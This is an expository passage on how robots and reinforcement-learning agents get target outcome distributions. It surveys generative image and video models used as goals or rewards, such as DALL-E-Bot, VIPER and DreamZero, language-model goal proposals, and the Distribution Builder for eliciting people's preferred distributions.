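Many systems draw one picture and treat it as the goal. If the table-laying robot draws a new picture every evening and reproduces it, its outcomes match p* in the long run, as with the bag of cards. If it draws once and keeps the picture, it has a 70% chance of laying a tidy table every evening and a 2% chance of breaking a cup every evening. One picture also doesn't show how much deviation is acceptable. If the fork is 2 cm from the plate in the picture, the robot would need many more pictures to tell whether 4 cm is also fine. Nor does one picture give the robot an alternative when something blocks the way. Wolf, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Robotic Manipulation*, note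 that many manipulation tasks have several equally valid solutions, and that a robot that has captured all of them can handle more arrangements of objects and more constraints.

More samples are easy to draw from a generative model, which is an advantage over demonstrations. Four recorded evenings will probably contain no broken cup, but a thousand generated pictures should include about twenty with one if the model assigns breakages a probability of 2%. However, these samples only estimate the model's probabilities, which may not resemble how often people break cups or how often anyone wants cups broken.

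### DALL-E-Bot

Kapelyukh and colleagues' robot starts with an overhead photograph of a messy table. One model outlines each object, and another writes a caption for it. The robot joins the nouns from these captions into a prompt such as "A fork, a knife, a plate, and a spoon, top-down". It also gives DALL-E 2 a mask of the pixels that mustn't change, such as those showing the table's edges or any object the robot isn't allowed to move. DALL-E 2 then generates a batch of pictures.

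The robot throws out pictures with the wrong number of objects or with movable objects that overlap. In the rest, it pairs each real object with a generated one, using CLIP (a model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers) to measure how alike they look. It keeps the picture with the best total match. It works out where each object should go by rotating and shifting the object's outline until it fits the generated one. A knife's outline fits almost equally well back to front, so the robot also compares visual features to tell the handle from the blade. Then it adjusts the spacing for differences in size, uses a depth camera to convert pixels into positions, and moves the objects one by one with a suction gripper.

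Forty people rated photographs of the results from 1 to 10 by how happy they would be if the robot had made that arrangement in their home. They gave 3,000 ratings in total.

| How the robot chose positions | Dining | Office | Fruit | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, without collisions | 2.03 | 3.56 | 2.94 | 2.84 |
| In a straight line | 4.08 | 3.36 | 3.13 | 3.52 |
| First generated picture, no filtering | 3.87 | 6.54 | 7.45 | 5.95 |
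| A new picture after each object | 4.88 | 7.37 | 9.59 | 7.28 |
| Full method | 8.01 | 7.56 | 9.81 | 8.46 |

The full method did well without any example arrangements. But on the dining table, using the first picture unfiltered was slightly worse than lining everything up, partly because the robot placed an object at random if the picture lacked it. So DALL-E 2's raw output was a poor target for a dining table, and the filter turned it into a good one. Filtering also reweights the distribution. A smashed cup would probably fail the object count, so the filter would turn (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) into (0.714, 0.286, 0), which describes a robot that never breaks a cup but keeps the other two outcomes in the same proportion.

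The ratings show that people liked the chosen arrangements, but not that the arrangements had the right distribution. The study also had no tables laid by people for comparison, though a smaller test did. Ten people laid the four dining objects as they liked, and the robot had to place one hidden object while the others stayed put. Its median error was 1.3 cm for the plate, about 2 cm for the knife and spoon, and 5 cm for the fork. Kapelyukh and colleagues measured each error from the nearest position the person would accept, because people often accepted several. A robot that always chose the same acceptable position would have scored as well as one that used them all.

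### Edited photographs as examples of success

DALL-E-Bot needs so much matching because the fork DALL-E 2 draws isn't the one on the table. Gao and colleagues' method, LfVoid, avoids this by editing the robot's own photograph. They first tune a pretrained image generator on pictures of the objects in the scene so that it reproduces them faithfully. Then they run the generator backwards, from the photograph to the random noise that would have produced it, and forwards again with a changed prompt, such as one that leaves out a stain. In the early steps they reuse the internal maps that determine the original picture's layout, so that the rest of the scene stays in place. Text alone didn't work for moving an object, so a person has to draw a box where it should go.

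LfVoid makes 1,024 edited pictures per task from randomly varied starting scenes. It trains a group of discriminators to tell these pictures from the agent's recent observations, and rewards the agent when an observation looks like one of the edited pictures. This resembles adversarial imitation, with edited pictures replacing the expert's states. Because the discriminators learn from many pictures, the target is a distribution over finished scenes rather than a single image.

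Gao and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks: wiping stains off a table, turning a light from red to green, and pushing a cube to a marked spot. They compared it with the same learning method using real goal images, which they made by changing the simulator directly.

| Source of the reward | Stain patches wiped | Light, success | Push, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score between the instruction and the camera image | 0.0 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
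| Pictures from a simpler editor (InstructPix2Pix) | 1.7 | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| LfVoid's edited pictures | 21.3 | 75.0% | 27.9% |
| Real goal images | 22.0 | 93.3% | 30.0% |

Good edits were almost as useful as real images for wiping and pushing. The result for the light is less certain, because the 75% has a standard deviation of 50 points, as it would if three of four training runs always succeeded and the fourth never did. On physical robots, Gao and colleagues checked the reward along five successful runs per task but didn't train a policy. The reward rose almost steadily, much as it did with real goal images.

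### Generated subgoals against real goal images

In both of these methods, the generated picture shows the finished task. *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (Black, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2023) introduces SuSIE, which instead generates a picture of what the scene should look like a short time from now. A separate policy, which never sees the instruction, tries to make the camera view match the picture. After a set number of steps, SuSIE generates another picture from the new view, and the process repeats until time runs out.

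Black and colleagues started from InstructPix2Pix, the image editor that did badly in Gao and colleagues' tests, and trained it further on 45,000 labelled robot recordings and about 75,000 clips of people handling objects. The model's target therefore comes partly from demonstrations, though not of the exact tasks tested. A version without web pretraining consistently produced poor images. In a scene with an unfamiliar background, adding the human clips raised success from 30% to 50%.

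They also gave a nearly identical policy real photographs of the finished task and compared the success rates:

| Test | Real photograph of the finished task | SuSIE's generated subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| New background, pepper that is hard to grip | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| New table surface, some new objects | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Simulated desk (the CALVIN benchmark) | 0.66 | 0.95 |

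The two columns differ in more than the source of the pictures, so the better results with generated pictures don't show that they are better than real ones. The real photograph shows only the end, while the generated pictures also show the steps on the way, including how the gripper should close on the pepper. Black and colleagues designed the comparison to test whether subgoals improve precision, and it supports the claim that they do. To compare the sources, they would have needed real photographs of the intermediate steps. Gao and colleagues' comparison is fairer in this respect because both sets of images showed the finished task. The real images did slightly better on all three tasks.

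SuSIE did less well in later tests by another group. Shridhar, Lo and James (2024), in *Generative Image as Action Models*, adapted it to 25 simulated tasks, where it succeeded 21.8% of the time. A policy without a goal image succeeded 39.6% of the time, and their own method, which draws the robot's next joint positions onto the camera image, succeeded 49.6% of the time. They attribute SuSIE's low score to its difficulty with exact pixel-level detail, which seems plausible given that it never inserted a USB stick. But they also had to build a new controller for SuSIE, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goal images.

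### Goal images in 2025 and 2026

DALL-E-Bot and LfVoid are now mainly of historical interest, but SuSIE's approach has become a component of larger systems. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that uses it. An image model with 14 billion parameters draws the near future from each of the robot's cameras. These images show details that an instruction like "open the fridge door" leaves out, such as how to grip the handle. The robot model can fold a T-shirt with a type of robot that had no laundry in its training data, about as well as expert human operators on their first attempts with that robot. This result can't be attributed to the goal images alone, because the model also trained on detailed instructions and on labels for the speed and quality of each recording.

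Other researchers ask for the picture in different ways. *GIFT* (2026) has a model complete a side-by-side image, with the robot's current view on the left and the same scene after the task on the right. *Image Generation as a Visual Planner for Robotic Manipulation* (Ye, 2025) has a model fill in a grid of nine frames, which is close to a video plan.

Image generators have improved enormously since 2022, but a top-ranked one can still produce poor goal images for a robot. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) compared generators on CALVIN while keeping the robot's policy fixed. With goals from Gemini 3 Pro Image, one of the top-ranked general editors, the robot completed 4.4% of five-step chains. It completed 30.9% with goals from a much smaller open model, which they had fine-tuned to predict where the moving objects are and where they'll end up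 before drawing the goal. If each step succeeded or failed independently, those rates would mean about 54% and 79% success per step. In practice, errors can also build up in the images, because each generated goal becomes the starting image for the next edit.

They then scored the pictures on 15 criteria. The robot's success correlated at about 0.9 with how often a generator showed the right object in the right final state, but not with photorealism.

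Part of the gap is probably because the fine-tuning data included about 22,000 examples from CALVIN. On a second benchmark of single-step tasks, designed to predict performance on real robots, Gemini 3 Pro Image came first and the fine-tuned model second. So the case for generative models holds up fairly well for single steps, where a general image editor with no robot training can now supply the best goal. For longer tasks, recordings from the robot's own environment still seem to help a great deal.

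### Goals in words

Language models can also propose outcomes, and an agent can ask for new ones as it explores. Agents that seek only novelty can explore useless variations indefinitely, such as every possible arrangement of the furniture. To make exploration less aimless, *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins et al., 2023) introduces ELLM, a method that describes the agent's surroundings to a language model, asks what to do next, and rewards the agent for carrying out any of the suggestions. It drops suggestions that the agent has already carried out in the same episode.

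In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, 64.9% of the suggestions were sensible and achievable. Another 13.6% didn't fit the situation, 16.4% went against common sense, and 5% were impossible under the game's rules. The game filtered out goals that couldn't be achieved, so none of the rewarded goals were impossible and only 1.1% didn't fit the situation. But 32.4% went against common sense, about double the share among the suggestions.

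ELLM agents reached about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents that sought only novelty reached fewer than three, and an agent rewarded for exactly the game's valid goals reached nine. ELLM agents fell short of nine partly because the language model's suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe. The pickaxe was in effect outside the target's support, and an agent may never learn to make something it gets no reward for making.

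For tidying a simulated house, Du and colleagues asked the model a yes-or-no question about every pairing of an object with a place, and accepted a pairing if the model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no". This discards most of the distribution, because a pairing at 0.51 counts the same as one at 0.99. Across four rooms, the model rejected 88–94% of the wrong places but accepted only 50–88% of the right ones. Some of its mistakes were debatable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table, which the benchmark counted as wrong.

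### Checking a sentence against the world

A robot can compare a goal image with its camera view, but a sentence needs translating first. In ELLM, a captioner describes what the agent has just done, and a second model, E, turns both the caption and the goal into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. The reward is

r = cos(E(caption), E(goal)) if this exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise

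where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. In a game, the software can supply correct captions for free. Du and colleagues also trained a captioner on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. It rarely missed a real achievement, but it often credited the agent with things that it hadn't done. The agents did somewhat worse with it, though still relatively well. The equivalent for the household robot would be a reward for a laid table when half the cutlery is still in the drawer.

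Gao and colleagues tested a reward that skips the caption and uses CLIP to score the sentence directly against the camera image. It did even worse, with no stains wiped. CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models that handle both images and text would probably score more accurately.

Other researchers have found ways to check a goal without comparing sentences. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model translates an instruction into a reward function with adjustable parameters, and the robot's controller computes the reward as the robot moves. In SayCan, a language model suggests actions, and the system uses learned estimates of what the robot can achieve to judge which are feasible.

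However good the check, "the table is laid" is true of thousands of different tables, and a target over sentences doesn't say how often each of them should occur. A picture model can fill that in. If d is a description, then

p*(x) = Σ_d p(d | s) · p(x | d, s)

with a language model supplying the probability of each description and an image model supplying the pictures that go with it. Ai and colleagues' robot works roughly like this. One model proposes the next subtask in words, and another draws what the scene should look like once it's done. A person can take over the words as well. The researchers talked the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer one instruction at a time, and they describe how such coaching can then train the model that proposes subtasks, so that the robot can do the task by itself.

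## The case for taking the target from video models

A video of someone laying a table shows the order, grip and speed of their actions as well as the finished table, so a target distribution over videos can favour one way of reaching an outcome over another. A picture of the finished table doesn't show that the tablecloth goes on before the plates or that people set glasses down gently.

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a reward based on one observation at a time can't capture behaviour that unfolds over time, such as the difference between laying a table and clearing it. A video model keeps track of the order. It gives each frame a probability that depends on the frames before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole video:

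p*(x_1, …, x_T) = Π_t p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

This could also help with the plates that should be all blue or all white, since a model given footage of three blue plates being put down can predict that the fourth will be blue. But video models use only a short span of recent frames. For most of their tasks, Escontrela and colleagues trained on 16 frames at a time. If a plate was last in view 20 frames ago, such a model has no information about the earlier plates' colour when it predicts the next one.

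### Scoring and sampling

A video model can supply a target in two ways. With scoring, the agent acts, and the model then computes the probability of the resulting video. With sampling, the model generates a video, and the agent then tries to reproduce what it shows.

Scoring an agent's behaviour requires a video model that can compute probabilities, at least approximately, and an agent that can practise until it finds behaviour that scores well. Sampling a video for the agent to follow requires no probabilities and little or no practice on the new task, but it does require a way to work out which actions would produce the video. Scoring a video is also much faster than generating one, which is partly why Escontrela and colleagues chose scoring.

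The two uses also treat the distribution differently. An agent that only seeks a high score needs only one very probable video, as with the cross-entropy objective. If an agent instead follows a fresh sample each time and can carry out every video it draws, it reproduces the model's whole distribution, like the robot with the bag of cards.

### Rewarding an agent for looking like the expert

Escontrela and colleagues' method, VIPER, scores. They compress each frame into a grid of codes, 8 by 8 for simple scenes, and train a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the next frame's codes from expert videos. They then freeze the model. At every step the agent acts, the model scores the new frame, and the agent learns from the reward

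r_t = ln p_θ(x_{t+1} | x_{t−k}, …, x_t) + β · r_expl

where k is the length of the model's memory and β sets the weight of a bonus for exploring. If the model gives each of a frame's 64 codes a probability of 0.9, the first term is −6.7. If it gives each code 0.5, the term is −44.4. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use this reward, and the videos don't need to record the expert's actions.

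Escontrela and colleagues add an exploration bonus because the most probable video may look nothing like a typical one. They give the example of a weighted coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but it will almost certainly never occur, and a typical sequence has about 400 tails. A model trained on images of handwritten digits likewise often assigns the highest probability to a blank background. To address this, they minimise the reverse KL divergence between the agent's videos and the model's, which adds the entropy of the agent's videos to the objective. In their tests, the agent's behaviour collapsed when they removed the bonus.

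However, the bonus is only a stand-in for entropy. Suppose the expert uses blue and white plates equally often. Whichever colour the agent picks, it scores ln 0.5, or −0.69, while a step that the expert always does the same way can score 0. The entropy term would add back the 0.69 for an agent that also used both colours equally. One of the two bonuses that they used instead measures how much the predictions of several learned models of the environment differ about the effect of an action. Those models soon all predict that reaching for a white plate produces a white plate, so the bonus fades and the agent has a reason to avoid situations in which the expert's behaviour varied. Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that if the expert or the environment is unpredictable, the agent may prefer states where the video model's predictions are more certain, even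 when those states are worse for the task.

The tests of VIPER covered 28 tasks: 15 with simulated bodies, 7 Atari games and 6 with a simulated robot arm. The agents saw only pixels and never received the task's true reward. On the simulated bodies and the games, they did nearly as well as agents trained on that reward. They did better on the robot arm, where the true reward arrives only after a long sequence of actions. VIPER also beat an adversarial method, most clearly when that method used a single classifier for many tasks. As in the tests of state matching, these scores measure skill and not variety.

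A video model predicts everything in the frame, including details that don't matter to the task. In the Pong videos, the expert never conceded a point, so the model had only seen the opponent's score at zero. Once the opponent scored, the agent became erratic, and hiding the scoreboard helped. With the robot arm, neighbouring frames looked so alike that the model gave a high probability to staying still, and the agents hardly moved until the researchers kept only every fourth frame. The model can also miss details that do matter, as in Breakout, where it lost the ball when the compression was too coarse.

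VIPER is a form of demonstration fitting that uses a video model where state matching uses a density model or classifier, and it scores short runs of frames instead of single states. The expert videos came from agents already trained on the true reward, and from a motion planner that was given the exact position of everything. The video model can generalize beyond its examples to some extent. Escontrela and colleagues trained one model on two types of robot arm doing overlapping sets of tasks, and its scores were good enough to train one arm on a task that only the other had demonstrated. They leave large text-to-video models to future work.

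### New videos and different bodies

A model that scores videos may also undervalue good behaviour that it hasn't seen before. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, found that the log-probability reward dropped sharply on new expert videos, even though the behaviour in them was just as good as in the training videos. Their alternative is to measure how much the model's predictions vary. They give a video diffusion model the last few frames, have it predict the next frame several times from different random noise, and reward the agent when the predictions agree:

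r = average of log p_θ(z | recent frames), over predictions z drawn from the model

The reward is the negative entropy of the model's prediction. The predicted frames had an average similarity of 0.941 after expert behaviour and 0.829 after random behaviour, on a scale where identical images score 1. Huang and colleagues report that the method beat the best alternatives by 38% and 35% on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, ten tasks in all.

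As a statement of the goal, though, this reward is further from matching a target distribution than VIPER's. It depends only on how concentrated the model's predictions for the next frame are, and not on how probable the agent's actual next frame was. A moment when the expert might have reached for either colour of plate therefore gets a lower reward than one with a single obvious next step. Huang and colleagues also add an exploration bonus and the task's success signal, so someone still has to define success.

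VIPER's other weakness is that the agent must look like the expert. Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, address it with XIPER, which redraws the agent's frames in the expert's style before scoring them:

r_t = ln p_θ( T(x_t) | T(x_{t−k}), …, T(x_{t−1}) ) + β · r_expl

Here T is a translation network trained on unpaired images of the agent and of the expert's body moving at random, while the video model learns from expert videos alone. Yang and colleagues changed the agent's colour from orange to grey in eight simulated tasks and thickened its body in three. VIPER still performed reasonably well with the new colour, but its performance collapsed with the new body. XIPER outperformed VIPER and two adversarial methods on most tasks.

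The translation has to be accurate. On a pole-balancing task, a slightly worse translation network made the agent fail completely, although easier tasks tolerated the same drop in quality. Yang and colleagues scored recordings of a real robot arm using expert videos from a simulator, and the rewards tracked the true ones well, but they didn't train a policy on the real arm. Learning from ordinary videos of people would also require translating from a human hand to a gripper, which is a much bigger change than a thicker pole. XIPER, like VIPER, still needs videos of an expert doing the task.

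### Generating a video and acting it out

Sampling can do without an expert for the task in question, because a general-purpose video model has seen many activities that nobody has recorded for a robot. An early example is UniPi, from *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (2023). Escontrela and colleagues describe it as a text-conditioned video generator that plans what should happen, followed by a second model that infers the actions. If x_0 is the current camera image and c is the instruction, the two steps are

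x_1, …, x_H ~ p(x_1, …, x_H | x_0, c)

a_t ~ p(a_t | x_t, x_{t+1})

where ~ means "drawn from". The first line draws a video H frames long. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action that would turn one frame into the next. It can learn from recordings of a robot doing almost anything, because it only has to know how the robot's movements change the picture. The instruction appears only in the first line, so everything specific to the task comes from the video model. If the actions reproduce each video exactly, the achieved distribution equals the generator's. (Generated videos can also show physically impossible events, which no choice of actions will reproduce.)

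Newer systems merge the two steps. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe DreamZero, a robot model from Nvidia with 14 billion parameters. They started from Wan 2.1, a pretrained model that turns an image into a video, and trained it further to generate the robot's next frames and its actions together. Write v for the future video, a for the actions, h for what the robot has seen so far and the position of its joints, and c for the instruction. Then

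p(v, a | h, c) = p(v | h, c) · p(a | v, h)

which is UniPi's division of labour inside one network. DreamZero predicts 1.6 seconds at a time. While the robot moves, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so errors in one clip don't carry over into the next. Generating a clip originally took 5.7 seconds, which is too slow for a moving robot. Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds, mostly through engineering, by running the model on two powerful chips.

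They compared DreamZero with two leading robot models, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which build on models of images and text instead of video. Task progress gives partial credit for unfinished attempts:

| Test | DreamZero | Better of the two others |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, familiar tasks in new places (progress) | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Two-armed robot, new tasks (progress) | 39.5% | 16.3% |
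| One-armed robot, new tasks (progress) | 49% | 33% |
| One-armed robot, new tasks (full success) | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The new tasks for the two-armed robot included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. DreamZero made roughly twice as much progress as the others on that robot, even though the other models had also trained on thousands of hours of recordings from other robots. Partial credit makes all the models look more capable than they are. The others often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was, and still received some credit. In the one-armed test with new tasks, DreamZero fully succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%), while the better of the other two models succeeded in 5.

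DreamZero's target comes from robot recordings as well as internet video. Ye and colleagues trained the two-armed version on about 500 hours of people operating the robot remotely in homes, shops, offices and other places. In a smaller training run, 500 hours of varied activity led to 50% progress on simple tasks, compared with 33% for 500 hours of repeated demonstrations. Performance also depended on the quality of the video model. A version with 5 billion parameters reached only 21% and tended to generate videos of things that weren't there.

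Demonstrations can also change the target when no actions are recorded. Ye and colleagues added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks, and progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors are large, at 8 to 10 points. But if the effect holds up, a small amount of video can correct a video model that doesn't depict a task accurately.

### When the video shows the wrong plan

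Ye and colleagues report that most of DreamZero's failures came from the generated video rather than the actions, and they illustrate two. In one, the robot was told to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard. The generated video showed it picking up the marker with its left hand and passing it to its right. The robot did the same and drew nothing. In the other, the robot should have opened an oven before picking up some bread. The video showed it picking up the bread first, and the robot got stuck at the oven with the bread in its gripper.

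In both cases the instruction was fine, but the robot competently carried out a different plan. A more accurate controller would only have followed the wrong plan more closely. This suggests that the robot's goal is the model's distribution over videos. An instruction affects that goal only indirectly, by changing which videos are probable, and it can fail to rule out the wrong one.

But two examples can't prove that the video caused the actions. One network produces both, so the same misreading of the instruction could explain both. Ye and colleagues also built a faster version that generates its actions in one step, while the video is still mostly noise. It averaged 74% progress at clearing a table, compared with 83% for the usual four-step version. The actions evidently don't depend on a finished video, so it is probably more accurate to place the goal in the model's joint distribution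 over videos and actions than in a clip that a person could watch.

This limits how much people can check. Someone could in principle watch each video and stop the robot if the plan looked wrong, but DreamZero can produce a new clip about seven times a second. A viewer who has forgotten that the oven is shut would also see nothing wrong in a 1.6-second clip of a gripper reaching for bread.

Short clips also weaken the original argument for video. Laying a table takes minutes, while DreamZero has a memory of about six seconds and predicts less than two seconds ahead. None of its videos shows the finished table until the last few moments of the task. The distribution over finished tables results from chaining hundreds of clips together, and nobody has specified or inspected it in advance.

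### Following a complete video

One way round this is to give the robot a video of the whole task before it starts. In *Entangle*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a robot model that can perform a task from one video of a person doing it, without further training. Like DreamZero, it predicts future frames and actions together, but it gets the task from the video instead of a written instruction. The video can be recorded or generated by a general-purpose video model.

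To train their model, Xiang and colleagues needed videos of people that matched robot recordings moment by moment. They had people re-enact about 5,300 recordings and used video generators to replace the robot's arms with human ones in another 16,000. They also penalised the model when its actions were closer to a different recording of the same task than to the one that matched the video. Without this penalty, a model can recognise the task from the first few frames and do it the usual way, ignoring the rest of the video.

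Their largest test with generated videos used seven simulated tasks that were absent from the model's simulator training, with 300 attempts at each. They compared the full model with one that they had trained and tested without videos:

| Task | With a generated video | Without a video |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object on a scale | 46.0% | 25.3% |
| Move a seal to a coloured target | 91.7% | 56.3% |
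| Open a microwave | 27.3% | 19.7% |
| Move a stapler to a pad | 86.7% | 57.7% |
| Put bread in a basket | 90.3% | 92.7% |
| Put a cup on a coaster | 74.3% | 69.3% |
| Stack three blocks in order | 70.3% | 2.3% |
| Average | 69.5% | 46.2% |

The video made little difference when the robot could guess the task from the objects, such as bread next to a basket. But the robot couldn't tell from three coloured blocks which should go at the bottom, so it needed the video to stack them. The model without videos got no instruction at all, so the comparison doesn't show that a video is better than a sentence. Zero-WAM, an earlier system that also follows generated videos, averaged 47.0%. It did much better on the microwave, at 59.0%, but stacked the blocks only 9.0% of the time. RoboICL, an agent run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 32.4% when Xiang and colleagues counted only first attempts.

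Each task used the same generated video throughout, so its target was a single sample. A bad video would have given all 300 attempts the wrong target.

On a physical robot, Entangle scored an average of 83.5 out of 100 on six new tasks, but the videos it was given were recordings of real people, not generated ones. One deliberately odd task, on which it scored 91, was to tip a block out of a dustpan, put a pen in the dustpan, and balance a brush on top of the pen holder. A video generator asked for a tidy desk would be unlikely to propose that arrangement, so a person probably has to supply unusual goals. Xiang and colleagues tried a generated video on the physical robot in only one example, in which the robot pushed a pen holder forward and gathered three pens beside it.

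A video also doesn't show whether the movements or the result matter more. Xiang and colleagues showed the robot a person passing a pen from one hand to the other and placing it in a holder. When they then ran the robot at an empty table, it made the handover motions with no pen. In another test, the person in the video moved a cloth in a circle and tossed it towards a picture frame. The full model copied the turn of the wrist closely but failed to toss the cloth. A version trained without the penalty for following other recordings copied only part of the circle but did toss it.

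## The case for asking people what distribution they want

Demonstrations show how often people break cups, and a generative model reflects how often broken cups appear in its training data. We can't tell from either frequency whether anyone wants a cup broken one evening in fifty. Only people can answer that, because it is a question about what ought to happen. People can also ask for outcomes that nobody has recorded and that generative models are unlikely to propose.

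What people do can be a poor guide to what they want. *Choosing Outcomes versus Choosing Products* (Goldstein, Johnson and Sharpe, 2008) describes a 2002 study in which Benartzi and Thaler forecast the retirement incomes that would result from people's own investment choices. Only 20% of people preferred their own distribution of possible incomes to that of the median member of their pension plan. Perhaps they couldn't foresee where their choices would lead, or hadn't updated them in a while. A target fitted to their behaviour would have given most of them a distribution they didn't prefer to the median member's.

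People can state a distribution outright, draw it, choose between pairs of outcomes, or pick out examples of success.

### A hundred markers and a budget

If people were simply asked what distribution of tables they want, most would put all the probability on a tidy one. That answer is sincere but doesn't help a robot that has to trade breakages against speed. People accept a worse outcome only when avoiding it means giving up something else, so a useful question has to state what they would give up.

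Sharpe, Goldstein and Blythe (2000), in *The Distribution Builder*, designed a tool that asks people saving for retirement what distribution of income they want. According to Decision Science News' *Build your own distribution builders*, a researcher called Kabus had used poker chips in a similar way in 1976. The 2008 version of the tool shows 100 markers and rows running from 0% to 200% of the saver's pre-retirement income. Each marker stands for a 1% chance, so putting 30 markers on the 100% row means a 30% chance of keeping the same income. One of the markers represents the saver, but she doesn't know which. When she submits her distribution, the other 99 disappear one by one, and the last marker shows the income she would have received.

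A meter shows what the distribution would cost in financial markets, and the saver can submit only a distribution that uses 99–100% of her budget. The budget is just large enough to put every marker on the 75% row, the risk-free option. Moving a marker above that row costs more, so she has to move others below it.

To calculate the cost, Sharpe and colleagues divide the future into equally likely states, which differ in how well the stock market has done. Each state has a price, which is the cost today of receiving one unit of income in that state and nothing in the others. Suppose there are three states with prices of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the budget is 75. An income of 75 in every state costs 75. Incomes of 60, 80 and 105 cost the same (0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 105), but their average is 81.7, so the saver gets a higher average by taking some risk. The same three incomes would cost 88.5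 with 105 in the most expensive state and 60 in the cheapest. The software always finds the cheapest arrangement, so the saver only has to think about the incomes.

### Reading off a utility function

A utility function, u, describes how much someone values each level of income. Sharpe and colleagues show how to recover part of it from a finished distribution. If the saver has chosen the affordable distribution with the highest average utility, then for each marker i

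s_i = K · u′(o_i)

where o_i is the income on the marker's row, s_i is the price of its state, and K is a constant. The slope u′(o_i) is the value of a little more income at that level. If the equation didn't hold, the saver could do better by moving some money from one state to another.

In the example with three states, the slopes at 60, 80 and 105 are in the ratio 5:3:2. A little extra income is therefore worth 2.5 times as much to this saver at 60 as at 105. With 100 markers, the tool provides up to 100 such points on the curve. Goldstein and colleagues summarised them by assuming that u′(o) = o^(−a), which turns the equation into a straight line:

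ln s_i = ln K − a ln o_i

The number a measures risk aversion. It is about 1.6 for the saver in the example. The median in the 2008 study was 6.1, which would make extra income about 30 times as valuable at an income of 60 as at 105.

The same reasoning shows why an agent shouldn't treat a budgeted distribution as a target to match. The saver in the example gives incomes of 60, 80 and 105 a probability of one third each. If the reward is the logarithm of the target probability, as it was for the table-laying robot, all three incomes earn the same reward. But the saver would much rather have 105 than 60, and accepts the chance of 60 only because of the budget.

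Similarly, someone might accept one broken cup in fifty because a more careful robot would take an hour to lay the table. If an upgrade let the robot work carefully in five minutes, matching the old distribution would mean breaking cups on purpose. The person's utility function wouldn't need to change, because it reflects the value of the outcomes, not the time or effort needed to achieve them. It therefore seems better to estimate the person's utility from the stated distribution and recalculate the best distribution whenever the time or effort needed changes.

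This estimate assumes that people take probabilities at face value. Many people treat a 1% chance as though it were larger, and Donkers, Lourenço and colleagues (2013), in *Using Preferred Outcome Distributions to Estimate Value and Probability Weighting Functions*, point out that a single distribution can't separate this habit from the value that someone places on an outcome. If w_i is the weight that the person gives to marker i, the equation becomes

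w_i · u′(o_i) = k · s_i

where k is another constant. One distribution only gives the product on the left. A second distribution, built under different prices, provides the missing information. The weight depends on the marker's rank and not on its price, so it is the same in both distributions and cancels when one equation is divided by the other.

Donkers and colleagues prove that two distributions are enough to recover both functions without assuming a shape for either. Older methods often need more than a hundred choices between gambles, and in some of them each gamble depends on earlier answers, so an early mistake affects later questions. In a laboratory study that gave participants a reason to answer honestly, the utility estimates were consistent with earlier research, and the measured distortion of probabilities was smaller than with other methods.

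### What the savers chose

Goldstein and colleagues tried the Distribution Builder on 152 Americans who had been saving for retirement for 5 to 30 years. Each person built two distributions in a row, starting from an empty screen both times. A year later, 85 of them returned and repeated the task, along with 73 people from a similar experiment.

| Comparison | Correlation | People |
|---|---|---|
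| Two distributions in the first session | 0.70 | 152 |
| Two distributions in the second session | 0.80 | 148 |
| First session against second, a year apart | 0.43 | 75 |

These correlations are between estimates of risk aversion, not the distributions themselves. Two distributions with quite different shapes could produce the same estimate, so the table may overstate how consistent people were. A correlation of 0.43 is low for something an agent might pursue for years. Some of the inconsistency comes from noise within each session, and correcting for this raises the correlation to 0.58. People with at least $25,000 saved were more consistent, with an uncorrected correlation of 0.58.

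The median estimate of risk aversion also rose with each attempt, from 4.3 for the first distribution to 6.1, 6.3 and 8.3. The second session included different people, but the rise within each session suggests that people became more cautious as they got used to the tool. Goldstein and colleagues think the low first figure may reflect learning. If so, a designer who asks someone only once may get a target that person would revise minutes later.

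The estimates did help to predict which of seven histograms of retirement income people would pick in another task, even when the two tasks were a year apart. But the estimates, age, income, gender and two risk questionnaires together explained only 12% to 32% of the variation in what people picked.

The layout of the screen probably mattered a great deal. Goldstein and colleagues had told participants that 75% of previous income was a typical goal, and had highlighted that row. It was the peak of 55% of the distributions, while the next most common peak, at 80%, accounted for 11%. This could be simple caution, since 75% was also the income that people could have without risk. In another version of the experiment, the researchers lowered the risk-free income to 60% but still recommended 75%. The combined distribution of all participants then had a peak at both values, which suggests that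 the recommendation had an effect of its own. (The combined figure doesn't show whether individuals had two peaks, or whether some people settled on 60% and others on 75%.)

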